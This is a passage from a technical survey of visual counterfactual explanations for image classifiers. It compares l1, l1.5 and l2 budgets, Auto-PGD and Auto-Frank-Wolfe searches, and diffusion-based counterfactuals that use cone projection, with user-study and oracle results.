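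If two pixel values have gradients of 4 and 1, the best step under $l_2$ moves the first value 4 times as far as the second, because the penalty for changing a value further grows in proportion to the change already made. Under $l_{1.5}$, this penalty grows only with the square root of the change, so the first value moves 16 times as far. With *p* = 1.1, it would move about a million times as far. Under $l_1$, the penalty stays constant, so the best step changes only the first value until it reaches 0 or 1, and then changes the second. Under $l_\infty$, both values move by the same amount.

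A photograph has far more than two values, and the background often fills most of it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the object covers 10% of the picture and has gradients of size 4, while the other 90% has gradients of size 1. The background then receives 69% of the total change from an $l_2$ step and 36% from an $l_{1.5}$ step. An $l_1$ step doesn't change the background until every value on the object has reached its limit. This concentration also causes the extreme colours, because an $l_1$ step may push only one of a pixel's red, green and blue values, all the way to 0 or 1.

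The formula describes a single step. The gradient changes with the image, so the finished counterfactual doesn't follow these ratios exactly, but each step favours large gradients in the same way.

The background changes under $l_2$ appear because the network responds weakly to the background, not because the search made an error. Small changes spread over many pixels add little to the $l_2$ distance, so the search can combine many weak effects. An $l_{1.5}$ budget leaves most of them out, which makes the strongest effects easier to see. A developer who suspects that her classifier responds to something faint and widespread, such as the lighting, may learn more from the $l_2$ image.

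### Auto-PGD

Projected gradient ascent is the simplest way to search within a budget. It moves the image along the gradient and, if the result lies outside the allowed set, projects it onto the set by replacing it with the nearest point inside. This projection is easy to compute for an $l_2$ ball. For example, if the change has size 15 and the budget is 12, we multiply the change by 12/15.

The result depends heavily on the step size. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found that with a fixed step size the search soon stops improving, and that giving it more steps doesn't help. Their Auto-PGD adjusts the step size as it goes. With *S* for the set of allowed images, $P_S$ for the projection onto it and *f* for the objective, each step computes

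$$z^{k+1}=P_S\big(x^k+\eta\,\nabla f(x^k)\big)$$

$$x^{k+1}=P_S\big(x^k+0.75\,(z^{k+1}-x^k)+0.25\,(x^k-x^{k-1})\big)$$

The last term is momentum, which keeps a quarter of the previous move. The step size η starts at 2ε, the full width of the ball, so that the search first explores widely. At fixed checkpoints, Auto-PGD halves η if either of two conditions holds:

- fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint increased the objective
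- the best value found so far hasn't improved since the last checkpoint, and η didn't change there either.

After halving η, the search restarts from the best image it has found. The checkpoints depend only on the total number of steps, so a user only has to choose that number. Boreiko and colleagues use 75 steps, which puts the first checkpoints at steps 17, 31, 43 and 53, with shorter gaps towards the end.

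Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of ordinary projected gradient ascent on 43 classifiers trained for $l_\infty$ robustness. With the usual cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 classifiers. These attacks only had to cause a mistake, but a counterfactual search has the same form and differs mainly in its objective.

### Frank-Wolfe steps and Auto-Frank-Wolfe

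Auto-PGD needs a projection, and whether an efficient one exists depends on the distance. The projections for $l_2$ and $l_\infty$ have formulas, while the one for $l_1$ has no formula but can be computed efficiently by an algorithm. *Empirical evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe methods for constructing white-box adversarial attacks* (2025) gives the extra computation for the $l_1$ projection as a reason to consider methods that don't need one. Boreiko and colleagues had no efficient projection for $l_{1.5}$, so they used the Frank-Wolfe algorithm.

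Frank-Wolfe never leaves the allowed set. At each step it finds the allowed image $s^k$ that would be best if the objective were exactly linear, and then moves part of the way towards it:

$$s^k=\arg\max_{s\in S}\,\langle s,\nabla f(x^k)\rangle,\qquad x^{k+1}=(1-\eta^k)\,x^k+\eta^k s^k$$

The ball and the range of legal pixel values are both convex, so every image on the straight line between two allowed images is also allowed. The new image is therefore allowed as long as $\eta^k$ lies between 0 and 1, and no projection is needed.

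Attackers had used Frank-Wolfe before. *A Frank-Wolfe Framework for Efficient and Effective Adversarial Attacks* (2018) combined it with momentum. Boreiko and colleagues note that it kept $\eta^k$ fixed, while a later method shrank it on a set schedule. Both methods require the user to tune a number. Both also ignored the limits on pixel values when computing $s^k$ and clipped the result to the range from 0 to 1 afterwards.

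Clipping wastes budget, most of all when *p* is close to 1. Under $l_1$, the best linear step without pixel limits changes a single value by the entire budget, say 400. After clipping, that value has changed by at most 1, and the rest of the budget is lost. Boreiko and colleagues therefore solve the linear problem with both constraints at once. Their Proposition 1 covers every *p* > 1. For an original image *x* and a gradient *w*, the best change δ with $\|\delta\|_p\le\epsilon$ and $x+\delta\in[0,1]^d$ is

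$$\delta_i^*=\operatorname{sign}(w_i)\cdot\min\{a_i,\,r_i\}$$

Here $a_i$ is the size given by the earlier formula when μ is set to a suitable value $\mu^*$, and $r_i$ is how far value *i* can move in the direction of its gradient before reaching its limit, which is $1-x_i$ if the gradient is positive and $x_i$ if it is negative. Every value moves by $a_i$, or to its limit if that is closer.

What remains is to find $\mu^*$. A smaller μ makes all changes larger, and value *i* reaches its limit once μ falls to $|w_i|/(p\,r_i^{\,p-1})$. Sorting these thresholds shows which values are at their limits for any given μ. Once this is known, a formula gives the μ that uses exactly the remaining budget:

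$$(p\,\mu^*)^{\frac{p}{p-1}}=\frac{\sum_{i\ \text{free}}|w_i|^{\frac{p}{p-1}}}{\epsilon^p-\sum_{i\ \text{at limit}}r_i^{\,p}}$$

The computation takes time proportional to $d\log d$ for $d$ pixel values, mostly because of the sorting. If the budget is large enough for every value to reach its limit, each one moves there.

With gradients of 4 and 1 again, *p* = 1.5 and a budget of 0.5, the best changes are 0.495 and 0.031 if neither value is limited. If the first value can change by only 0.3, clipping reduces its change to 0.3 and leaves the second alone, so the objective rises by 4 × 0.3 + 0.031 = 1.23. The exact solution gives the freed budget to the second value, which then changes by 0.33, and the objective rises by 1.53. In the experiments, the gain from using the exact solution instead of clipping was small but consistent.

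Auto-Frank-Wolfe combines these linear steps with the checkpoints and restarts of Auto-PGD. The step size differs between versions of the paper. An early version starts it at 0.75 for every distance and halves it under Auto-PGD's two conditions. The later version gives $M/(2+\sqrt k)$ in the main text but $M/\sqrt{k+2}$ in the appendix, where *k* counts the steps and *M* is a scale factor. With *M* = 2, the first two step sizes from the appendix formula are 1.41 and 1.15. A step larger than 1 goes past $s^k$ and can leave the allowed set, which Frank-Wolfe is supposed to prevent. The main-text formula starts at 1, so it is more plausible, but anyone who reimplements the method should check which one the published code uses.

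Boreiko and colleagues tested Auto-Frank-Wolfe on 1,000 ImageNet images with an $l_2$ budget of 12, because they could compare it with Auto-PGD under $l_2$. It reached a higher average log-probability than all fifteen tuned settings of the older Frank-Wolfe attacks, but did slightly worse than Auto-PGD. On CIFAR10, two settings with a shrinking step size beat Auto-Frank-Wolfe, but a user would have to find such a setting again for each classifier and distance.

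The search uses Auto-PGD for $l_1$ and $l_2$ counterfactuals and Auto-Frank-Wolfe for $l_{1.5}$. It runs five times from random starting points and keeps the image with the highest target probability. Comparing $l_{1.5}$ with the other distances therefore also compares the two algorithms. This probably matters little, since the two gave similar final probabilities on 10,000 $l_2$ counterfactuals, with Auto-PGD only slightly ahead.

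### Evidence for the $l_{1.5}$ distance

To find out whether people prefer the $l_{1.5}$ images, Boreiko and colleagues showed 18 machine-learning researchers counterfactuals for 94 target images, all computed for the same ImageNet network with multiple-norm robustness. For each image, participants saw the $l_1$, $l_{1.5}$ and $l_2$ versions and marked which looked realistic, which introduced meaningful features of the target class, and which made subtle but understandable changes. They could mark several versions or none. The table gives the percentage of positive answers.

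| Property | $l_1$ | $l_{1.5}$ | $l_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 23.5 | 38.2 | 33.8 |
| Meaningful features | 37.5 | 63.1 | 64.0 |
| Subtle changes | 34.7 | 49.1 | 41.5 |

An earlier version of the paper reported higher percentages, such as 49.4% instead of 38.2% for the realism of $l_{1.5}$, but the order of the three distances was the same for every property.

The $l_1$ distance is far behind the other two on subtlety, realism and meaningful features. The gaps between $l_{1.5}$ and $l_2$ are smaller. If every participant judged all 94 images and all answers were independent, the difference would be about 4.5 standard errors for subtlety, 2.7 for realism and 0.5 for meaningful features. Answers from the same person or about the same image are not independent, so these figures are only a rough guide. Still, $l_{1.5}$ seems to make the change look subtler and, on somewhat weaker evidence,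 the image more realistic. The two distances seem about equally good at bringing out the target class.

Even with the best distance, the participants found fewer than two in five counterfactuals realistic. The study didn't test whether seeing the images helped people predict the network's behaviour, which is what an explanation is for. Machine-learning researchers may also find such images easier to interpret than other people do.

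A second test needed no human judges. The ImageNet-S dataset marks which pixels of an ImageNet photograph belong to the object. For 2,048 photographs with a single connected object, Boreiko and colleagues computed how the total change was distributed over the pixels. On average, 57% of the change fell on the object under $l_{1.5}$, compared with 45% under $l_2$. The average distance from a changed pixel to the object, weighted by the size of the change, was 14.4 pixels under $l_{1.5}$ and 21.2 under $l_2$.

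They also measured how well the changed region matched the object. They defined the changed region as the most strongly changed pixels that together made up 95% of the total change. They then computed the intersection over union, which is the area shared by the region and the object divided by the area covered by either, and equals 1 for a perfect match. It was 0.38 for $l_{1.5}$, 0.35 for $l_2$ and only 0.05 for $l_1$, whose changes lay mostly on the object but covered very little of it.

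The difference between 0.38 and 0.35 is small, and both values are hard to interpret without a baseline. A change spread evenly over the picture would score roughly the object's share of the area, so if the objects filled about a third of their pictures, $l_2$ would do no better than an even spread. The other two measures show a clearer difference between the distances.

None of these measures should be a goal in itself. As Boreiko and colleagues acknowledge, a counterfactual may have to change pixels outside the object, for example when the new animal has a longer tail. If a classifier recognises cows by the grass, a faithful counterfactual changes the grass and scores badly. The $l_{1.5}$ distance still allows such changes, because it favours large gradients wherever they are. The watermark lettering on the apple appeared with both $l_{1.5}$ and $l_2$, so a developer can find such faults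 with either distance. The $l_1$ images had too many artefacts to be useful.

The $l_{1.5}$ distance does not always give the best FID. For the multiple-norm robust ImageNet network, the average FID over test and out-distribution images was 14.8 with $l_{1.5}$, 15.5 with $l_2$ and 22.6 with $l_1$. Before multiple-norm training, the same network did slightly better with $l_2$ (15.6) than with $l_{1.5}$ (16.4). The advantage of $l_{1.5}$ in realism therefore seems to depend on whether the classifier can withstand concentrated changes.

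On CIFAR10, $l_{1.5}$ had the best average FID for all of the seven classifiers except RATIO, but some of the differences were tiny, such as 26.3 versus 26.7 for the robust classifier GU+FT. The FID improved most for BiT-M, the standard network, falling on test images from 55.4 with $l_2$ to 12.2 with $l_{1.5}$. The explanations did not improve, though, because the network reached full confidence well inside the $l_{1.5}$ ball and the search stopped after changing the images very little. On out-distribution images, BiT-M's FID was still 62.7.

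### How large the budget should be

The same budget number allows different changes under each distance. The table lists the ImageNet budgets that Boreiko and colleagues used. For each budget, it shows how many brightness levels each pixel value would shift if the search spread the change evenly over all 150,528 values, and how many values the search could instead change by the full range from 0 to 1.

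| Distance | Budget | Even shift (levels of 255) | Full-range changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| $l_1$ | 400 | 0.7 | 400 |
| $l_{1.5}$ | 50 | 4.5 | 354 |
| $l_2$ | 12 | 7.9 | 144 |

They chose the budgets so that the classifier usually became confident and meaningful changes were visible. They also wanted the distances to be comparable. An $l_{1.5}$ counterfactual with a budget of 50 has an average $l_2$ size of 11.0, close to the 12 allowed in the $l_2$ search. The comparison between these two is therefore reasonably fair, although different budgets could change the user ratings, particularly for subtlety.

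No single budget suits every target. For one photograph of a coral reef, which the network had labelled "Gila monster", an $l_{1.5}$ budget of 50 raised the confidence in "volcano" to 0.91, and a budget of 75 raised it to 1.00. For "valley", the same budgets gave 0.79 and 0.94, and a budget of 100 gave only 0.98. Using 50 for both targets would leave the change to "valley" incomplete, while using 100 would allow more change than necessary for "volcano".

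Some changes require more recolouring than the budget allows. With an $l_{1.5}$ budget of 100, Boreiko and colleagues failed to turn a soccer ball into a tennis ball. Turning a white pixel pure yellow means lowering its blue value from 1 to 0, and the budget allows only $100^{1.5}=1{,}000$ changes of that size. A ball 100 pixels wide has about 7,850 pixels. Lowering the blue value only to 0.5, which gives a paler yellow, would be possible for about 2,800 of them, still well short of the whole ball. The black patches need even larger changes.

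In this case, the classifier's confidence stayed below 0.8 even at the largest budget, whereas a successful counterfactual can typically reach 0.97 or more after calibration. Such low confidence is a useful warning only if the classifier doesn't become confident before the target's features appear.

In the user study, participants gave the lowest ratings to the changes from a paddle to a bearskin hat and from a lakeside to a geyser, and the highest to those from a promontory to a volcano and from a hummingbird to a brambling, a kind of finch. A promontory is already shaped much like a volcano, while a paddle has almost nothing in common with a tall fur hat. Raising the budget doesn't always help with such distant pairs. For the geyser, the researchers tried several $l_2$ budgets, but the images either showed no meaningful sign of a geyser or differed greatly from the original.

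For this reason they usually picked target classes close to the original one. WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning, groups the ImageNet classes into a tree, and they used branches of three to ten classes, such as geological formations. This restriction improves the pictures but narrows what they show. A developer sees how the network distinguishes a cliff from a valley, but not why it might confuse a cliff with a lizard.

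On CIFAR10, the search can often move between distant classes, such as ship and cat. Boreiko and colleagues attribute this to the images' low resolution. Their budget is also larger relative to image size than on ImageNet. Spread evenly over 3,072 values, the CIFAR10 $l_{1.5}$ budget of 6 shifts each value by 7.2 brightness levels, compared with 4.5 for the ImageNet budget of 50.

Other failures depend more on the scene than on the size of the budget. When the target was a crutch and the photograph showed a flagpole beside a lighthouse and the sea, the search produced a ghostly crutch over the flagpole, since nothing else in the picture could plausibly become one. In another image, a compass gained the numerals of a digital watch but was otherwise unchanged. Although the transformation is incomplete, it is a good explanation because it shows that the network associates those numerals with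 digital watches.

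## Explaining a standard classifier with a robust classifier's gradients

Image-space counterfactuals are readable only for robust classifiers, so a developer who uses a more accurate standard classifier can't explain it with them. In *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues (2022) set out to explain the standard classifier directly. They generate the picture with a diffusion model, which keeps it realistic, and use the gradient of a second, robust classifier to steer the changes towards something people can see. The robust classifier is meant only to help explain the standard one, so it matters how much of the finished picture comes from it.

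### Guiding a diffusion model with a classifier

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. To train one, researchers mix photographs with random noise at *T* levels of strength. If $x_0$ is the photograph and ε is noise from a standard normal distribution, the noisy image at level *t* is

$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon$$

The number $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from almost 1 at the first level to almost 0 at the last, where practically nothing of the photograph remains. A network learns to estimate ε from $x_t$. Generating a new picture starts from pure noise and works backwards one level at a time. At each level the network computes a mean $\mu_\theta$ and a variance $\Sigma_\theta$ from the current noisy image, and the slightly cleaner image $x_{t-1}$ is a random draw from the normal distribution with these values.

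The diffusion model that Augustin and colleagues use learned from ImageNet photographs without class labels, so on its own it could produce a photograph of anything. Classifier guidance, a technique by Dhariwal and Nichol, steers it towards a target class *y* by shifting the mean of every step along a classifier's gradient:

$$\mu_t=\mu_\theta+\Sigma_\theta\,\nabla_{x_t}\log p(y\mid x_t)$$

The denoising makes the image look more like a photograph, and the shift raises the classifier's probability for the target class.

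An ordinary classifier has a problem with this, because $x_t$ is noisy and the classifier learned from clean photographs. Dhariwal and Nichol trained special classifiers on noisy images, but a developer wants to explain the classifier she already has. Augustin and colleagues take their solution from Blended Diffusion, an image-editing method. The diffusion network has already estimated the noise, so we can put its estimate $\varepsilon_\theta$ into the first equation and solve for the photograph:

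$$\hat x_0=\frac{x_t-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

The classifier then receives this estimate of the clean image instead of $x_t$. The estimate is rough when the noise is strong, because any error in $\varepsilon_\theta$ is multiplied by $\sqrt{(1-\bar\alpha_t)/\bar\alpha_t}$. That factor is 1 when $\bar\alpha_t$ is 0.5 and about 10 when it is 0.01.

Väth and colleagues tested how much the estimate matters by giving the classifier the noisy image instead and leaving the rest of the method unchanged. The share of valid counterfactuals fell from 95% to 37% for ConvNeXt and from 90% to 35% for a standard Swin transformer, both highly accurate ImageNet classifiers. The share didn't change for an adversarially trained classifier or for one trained on noisy images. However, using the estimate means that the gradient with respect to $x_t$ has to pass back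 through the diffusion network as well as the classifier, and this step needed the most memory in their experiments.

### Staying close to the original

Guidance alone would produce a picture of the target class unrelated to the original photograph. Augustin and colleagues make two changes so that the picture stays related to the original.

The first is to start halfway. They add noise to the original photograph up to level 100 of 200 and remove it from there, so that the rough layout survives while details can change. They also tried starting at a quarter and three quarters of the levels, and found that half gave the best balance between closeness to the original and visible class features. Wang, Che and colleagues (2025), who explain video classifiers in *Back to the Feature*, point out that the later stages of denoising mostly form local texture, so a process that starts there can hardly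 make large structural changes.

The second change is a term that pulls the image back towards the original. It uses the $l_1$ distance between the original and the estimated clean image. Choosing its weight is difficult, because the gradients of the classifier and of the distance differ in size from image to image. Augustin and colleagues therefore divide each gradient by its own length. With *a* for the gradient of the target's log-probability and *b* for the gradient of the distance, the shift is

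$$g=C_c\,\frac{a}{\|a\|_2}-C_d\,\frac{b}{\|b\|_2},\qquad \mu_t=\mu_\theta+\Sigma_\theta\,\|\mu_\theta\|_2\,g$$

with $C_c=0.1$ and $C_d=0.15$ for every image and every classifier. When they adapted Blended Diffusion to the same task, which doesn't rescale the gradients in this way, no fixed setting worked. As they raised the distance weight from 100 to 1,000, the confidence in "guinea pig" for a photograph of a weasel fell from 0.86 to 0.05, while the confidence in "cheetah" for a lynx first fell and then ended higher than it had started.

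The ordinary gradient of a log-probability usually shrinks as the probability approaches 1, so guidance normally fades once the classifier is confident. Because the division fixes the gradient's length, guidance here is as strong at a confidence of 0.99 as at 0.1. The result therefore changes the image more than is needed to flip the decision, as do the image-space counterfactuals, which use their whole budget.

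Because every step includes a random draw, repeated runs give slightly different counterfactuals for the same photograph. An ordinary gradient search does this only if it starts from different points. However, the method is slow. A batch of six pictures took three minutes on one graphics processor, and five minutes with a second classifier.

### Cone projection

Even with a realistic generator, a standard classifier's gradient can produce changes that are nearly invisible. Augustin and colleagues used the gradient of a standard Swin transformer to guide the diffusion model in turning a ladybug into a weevil. The classifier's confidence in "weevil" reached 0.99, but the picture hardly changed. The published version of the paper adds that this happens even when the gradient is averaged over several altered copies of the image, which should cancel some of the noise.

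They therefore bring in a robust classifier, the ImageNet network with multiple-norm robustness from Boreiko and colleagues. Let *v* be the gradient of the explained classifier and *w* the gradient of the robust one, both for the target class. All directions within an angle α of *v* form a cone around it. If *w* lies inside the cone, the method uses *w* as it is. If *w* lies outside, the method projects it onto the edge of the cone:

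$$P(w)=\begin{cases}w & \text{if }\angle(v,w)\le\alpha\\[2pt] \langle u,w\rangle\,u & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad u=\cos\alpha\,\frac{v}{\|v\|_2}+\sin\alpha\,\frac{w_\perp}{\|w_\perp\|_2}$$

Here $w_\perp$ is the part of *w* perpendicular to *v*, and *u* is the direction on the cone's edge that is nearest to *w*. The angle α is 30 degrees in all the main experiments.

For example, suppose that in two dimensions the explained classifier's gradient is (1, 0) and the robust classifier's is (0, 1). Then *u* is (0.87, 0.5), its dot product with the robust gradient is 0.5, and the projection is half of *u*, or (0.43, 0.25). The next step divides this by its length, which gives (0.87, 0.5) again. Since 0.87² is about 0.75, three quarters of the squared length lies along the explained classifier's gradient and one quarter along the robust classifier's.

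The example is also close to the usual case. An image of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 values, and in a space with that many dimensions, two unrelated directions are almost always within half a degree of perpendicular. Unless the two classifiers have learned something in common about the image, their gradients will look like the pair in the example.

The explained classifier therefore supplies most of the combined gradient. But its gradient alone left the ladybug almost unchanged, so the visible weevil must depend on the quarter that comes from the robust classifier. Augustin and colleagues' test of different angles supports this. With ConvNeXt as the explained classifier, angles of up to 15 degrees often produced no class features, while angles of 30 degrees or more produced them in every picture. For perpendicular gradients, the robust classifier's share of the squared length is $\sin^2\alpha$,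 which is 7% at 15 degrees, 25% at 30 degrees and 59% at 50 degrees. They chose 30 degrees to stay as close as possible to the classifier they wanted to explain.

They justify the method by saying that the projected gradient is always an ascent direction for the explained classifier, meaning that a small enough step along it raises the probability of the target. The formula they print doesn't guarantee this. If θ is the angle between the two gradients, the factor in front of *u* is

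$$\langle u,w\rangle=\|w\|_2\cos(\theta-\alpha)$$

which is negative when θ exceeds 90 degrees plus α. At α = 30 degrees, the projection therefore raises the explained classifier's score only while the gradients are less than 120 degrees apart. Suppose that they are 150 degrees apart, with the explained gradient at (1, 0) and the robust one at (−0.87, 0.5). The formula gives (−0.43, −0.25), which points away from the target class, and the division by length then turns it into a full-sized step in the wrong direction.

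To first order, the step can't lower the robust classifier's score, although Augustin and colleagues also remark that it may. The product of the projected gradient with *w* is $\langle u,w\rangle^2$, which is never negative. The printed formula gives no such guarantee for the explained classifier's score. The paper states neither this result nor the three-quarters share, but both follow from its formula.

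The flaw is probably rare, since the angle between unrelated gradients stays near 90 degrees. It would matter most when the two classifiers strongly disagree, which is when the explained classifier should decide the direction. Anyone who reimplements the method should check whether the published code treats angles above 120 degrees separately. A simple fix would be to use *v* alone for those angles.

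### What the diffusion model adds

Augustin and colleagues compared their counterfactuals numerically with image-space ones under the $l_{1.5}$ distance and with those from their adaptation of Blended Diffusion. They used a robust classifier because image-space counterfactuals need one, so the comparison leaves out cone projection and measures only the diffusion model's contribution.

They also changed how they compute the FID so that a method can't score well by leaving the images unchanged. They divided the ImageNet classes into two groups, changed images from each group into related classes of the other, and compared the results with real photographs from the target group. The unaltered original photographs score 41.5.

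In the user study, 20 researchers in machine learning and related fields rated 44 counterfactuals per method on the three questions Boreiko and colleagues had used. The last three rows give the percentage of positive answers.

| Measure | Diffusion counterfactuals | Image-space, $l_{1.5}$ | Blended Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average FID (lower is better) | 17.6 | 25.6 | 27.9 |
| LPIPS distance from the original | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.58 |
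| Mean confidence in the target | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| Meaningful features | 62.0 | 48.4 | 38.7 |
| Realistic | 34.7 | 24.6 | 52.2 |
| Subtle changes | 45.0 | 50.6 | 31.0 |

The diffusion model makes the target class easier to recognise and the images more like photographs, but it changes the originals much more. The high realism rating for Blended Diffusion is misleading, because participants could call an image realistic even if it didn't show the target class. Blended Diffusion often failed to add features of that class, either because it changed too little or because it made large but meaningless changes. For example, it was supposed to turn a siamang, a black-furred ape, into a gorilla, but it left the photograph unchanged. Of the participants, 80% called the result realistic and only 20% saw meaningful gorilla features.

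The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the image-space method. Augustin and colleagues gave it an $l_{1.5}$ budget of 150, three times that in the earlier user study by Boreiko and colleagues, because this raises the confidence and still changes the images less than the other two methods do. Participants found 24.6% of the $l_{1.5}$ images realistic, compared with 38.2% in the earlier study. The participants and pictures were different, but a larger budget also allows more artefacts.

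The 2022 paper relies on example pictures to evaluate cone projection for standard classifiers. Augustin and colleagues applied the method to Swin, ConvNeXt and an EfficientNet and obtained recognisable turtles, wolves and mushrooms, mostly at confidences above 0.9. Changing a mosque into a stupa, a Buddhist monument, altered mainly the roofs and towers for all three classifiers. These examples show that the method can produce visible class features for standard classifiers, but not how often it does so or whether the standard or the robust classifier is responsible for them.

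### Other classifiers as judges

Väth and colleagues tested the method independently a year later, on far more images. They used the following seven classifiers:

- the multiple-norm robust ResNet-50, which is also the helper
- AlexNet, an older and much less accurate network
- a UNet classifier that had been trained on noisy images for use in diffusion guidance
- ConvNeXt and Swin, the two most accurate
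- SimCLR, whose features come from training without labels
- a copy of AlexNet with random weights, which has learned nothing

The experiment used 50 photographs from each of six classes and changed each photograph separately towards eleven target classes. Repeating this for all four combinations of with or without cone projection and with or without the clean-image estimate produced 13,200 pictures per classifier and 92,400 in total.

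For each explained classifier, the others served as oracles, and the score is the percentage of pictures that an oracle assigns to the target class. The table gives the lowest and highest scores among the oracles, excluding the random network. For each starting class, the scores cover only the most closely related pair of classes, such as cheetah and leopard, so each score is based on 300 pictures.

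| Explained classifier | Valid | Oracle scores | Valid, no cone projection | Oracle scores, no cone projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | 84 | 66–76 | 84 | 65–76 |
| AlexNet | 99 | 32–43 | 98 | 3–10 |
| UNet | 99 | 36–57 | 95 | 5–30 |
| ConvNeXt | 95 | 28–54 | 83 | 1–20 |
| Swin | 90 | 30–64 | 71 | 1–28 |
| SimCLR | 45 | 7–20 | 57 | 1–3 |
| Random weights | 0 | 14–23 | 0 | 0–4 |

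Other networks usually detect the target class only in the robust classifier's counterfactuals. The counterfactuals for AlexNet, UNet, ConvNeXt and Swin score below 50% in 12 of 16 cases, although nearly all of them are valid. The helper gives the lowest score for each of these four classifiers, between 28% and 36%, even though its gradient helped to make the pictures.

Some of the higher scores should be interpreted cautiously. ConvNeXt assigned 64% of Swin's counterfactuals to the target class, more than any other oracle did, but both networks were first trained on the same larger collection of ImageNet photographs, so they may share features that people wouldn't accept as belonging to the class. The scores also vary greatly between starting classes, with standard deviations of 13 to 23 points for these four classifiers.

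Without cone projection, the pictures still changed the explained classifier's decision in most cases, but the oracles rarely assigned them the new class. Cone projection is therefore essential for getting visible class features out of standard classifiers. Among the non-robust networks, UNet kept the highest scores overall, at least from the oracles other than the helper. This fits UNet's training on noisy images.

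SimCLR is an exception, because cone projection made its counterfactuals valid less often. Väth and colleagues suggest that its gradients differ greatly in direction from the helper's. If they are sometimes more than 120 degrees apart, the printed formula would lower the target probability, which could contribute to the drop in validity. Measuring the angles for SimCLR would test this.

The method also depends on choosing a sensible target. When Väth and colleagues used the ten less closely related targets for each starting class, such as a food for a photograph of an animal, the share of valid counterfactuals for Swin fell from 90% to 55%, and ConvNeXt's score for them from 64% to 30%.

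The random network has learned nothing and its gradient contains no information about any class, so a method that explains classifiers should produce nothing recognisable for it. The network assigned none of its 300 counterfactuals to the target class, but the oracles assigned 14% to 23% of them to that class, compared with 4% or less without cone projection. The class features in these pictures can only have come from the helper.

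The same experiment shows that much of the change comes from adding noise and removing it rather than from either classifier. Without cone projection, pictures made with the random network's meaningless guidance still had an average LPIPS distance of 0.22 from the originals, compared with 0.25 for Swin. A user who compares a diffusion counterfactual with its original will therefore see differences unrelated to the classifier's decision. Running the diffusion model on the same photograph without guidance would help her recognise them.

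### Whose decision the picture explains

Wang and colleagues object that the changes under cone projection depend partly on the robust classifier, and so may not reflect how the explained classifier decides. They guide their own method with the explained classifier alone. An argument in *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* itself supports their objection. Augustin and colleagues criticise an earlier method there for using a generator trained with class labels, because information about the class should ideally come only from the explained classifier. A robust classifier trained on the same labels also brings in class information from outside the explained classifier.

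Augustin and colleagues took a stricter view in 2020. They wanted the classifier itself to learn which changes are meaningful, and they rejected imposing this through a generative model. Cone projection drops that requirement so that the method can be used on more accurate classifiers.

The case for this compromise is strongest in medicine. Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues (2023), in *Generating Realistic Counterfactuals for Retinal Fundus and OCT Images using Diffusion Models*, trained standard and robust networks to recognise eye diseases. The robust networks were considerably less accurate, so the researchers used cone projection to explain the standard ones. In their user study, ophthalmologists and AI experts couldn't tell the resulting pictures from real scans. A doctor would rather understand the more accurate classifier, but she can't tell from a perfectly realistic lesion which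 of the two networks put it there.

Two observations suggest that the helper doesn't fully determine the counterfactuals. First, Augustin and colleagues replaced it with two other robust networks and found that the pictures for a given standard classifier changed little, about as much as between two random runs. This is weak evidence, because all three helpers were multiple-norm robust ImageNet classifiers and may have learned the same features. Second, the lettering on apples appears in the helper's own counterfactuals for "granny smith", but not in those it produced together with Swin or ConvNeXt. If the helper alone determined what was added, the lettering should have appeared there too, although this comparison involves only a few pictures.

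The oracle scores support the same conclusion. With UNet as the judge, Swin's gradient alone scored 6%, and the helper combined with the random network scored 22%. Swin and the helper together scored 45%, more than the sum of the two. The pattern is the same with AlexNet, ConvNeXt and the robust network as judges. So the explained classifier seems to affect what appears in the picture, and the helper seems to affect it a good deal as well. The scores don't show which classifier contributed a particular feature, which a user looking at a single counterfactual needs to know.

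Väth and colleagues propose a rejection step, which discards every picture that the explained classifier doesn't assign to the target class. This step takes little computation and is worth doing, and it would have removed all the random network's pictures. It helps little with trained classifiers, however. It would discard only 1% of AlexNet's counterfactuals and 5% of ConvNeXt's, and the oracles would still not assign most of the rest to the target class.

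The step can't do more because a standard classifier's decision is so easy to change. Suppose a counterfactual turns a cheetah into a leopard, complete with rosettes. The robust classifier's gradient may have added the rosettes while an invisible pattern along the explained classifier's gradient changed the decision. The picture is valid and passes the test, but the explained classifier may have ignored the rosettes. The low oracle scores show that features that don't really matter for the class are enough to flip the decision, but not how much those features count on ordinary photographs. Väth and colleagues therefore go too far when they read the scores as a sign that most of these classifiers rely on such features and that users should trust the classifiers less.

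A better test would generate the counterfactual using only the robust classifier and then show it to the standard classifier. If the standard classifier's decision changes, a pattern computed from its gradient cannot be the cause, and the visible features are probably responsible.

Väth and colleagues' results include this experiment, although they used it to judge the robust classifier. In the first row of the table, only the robust classifier's gradient guided the diffusion model, and the standard classifiers were the "oracles". AlexNet assigned 72% of these pictures to the target class, UNet 76%, ConvNeXt 69% and Swin 66%. So for about two thirds to three quarters of the pictures, the features that the robust classifier's gradient adds are enough for a standard classifier to assign the target class, without cone projection.

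The remaining pictures are more interesting for a developer, because either they show features that satisfy the robust classifier but not her own, or the robust search itself failed on them. Cone projection makes 90% of Swin's counterfactuals valid, but it hides many of these disagreements, because a user can no longer tell whether Swin responded to the feature she sees or to the part of the change she can't see. Later methods try to avoid this problem by not using a robust classifier. *DiG-IN* (2024), for example, optimises the inputs of a diffusion model instead.

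## Methods that do without a robust classifier

Cone projection can explain an accurate standard classifier, but it needs a robust classifier trained on much the same classes, which a developer may not have. The robust classifier's gradient also influences the pictures. In *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations*, Farid, Schrodi and colleagues (2023) measured the angle between the gradients of the robust classifier and the explained classifier while generating counterfactuals for 100 images. The angle exceeded 60 degrees in about 98% of cases, so with a 30-degree cone the method almost never used the robust gradient unchanged. In their example pictures, leaving out the explained classifier made little visible difference.

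Other methods use only the explained classifier, which does not have to be robust, and a generative model. The search must still keep faint, noisy patterns out of the image, and these methods use the generative model to do this. Some filter the altered image, some clean the classifier's gradient, and some restrict what the search can change.

### Filtering the altered image

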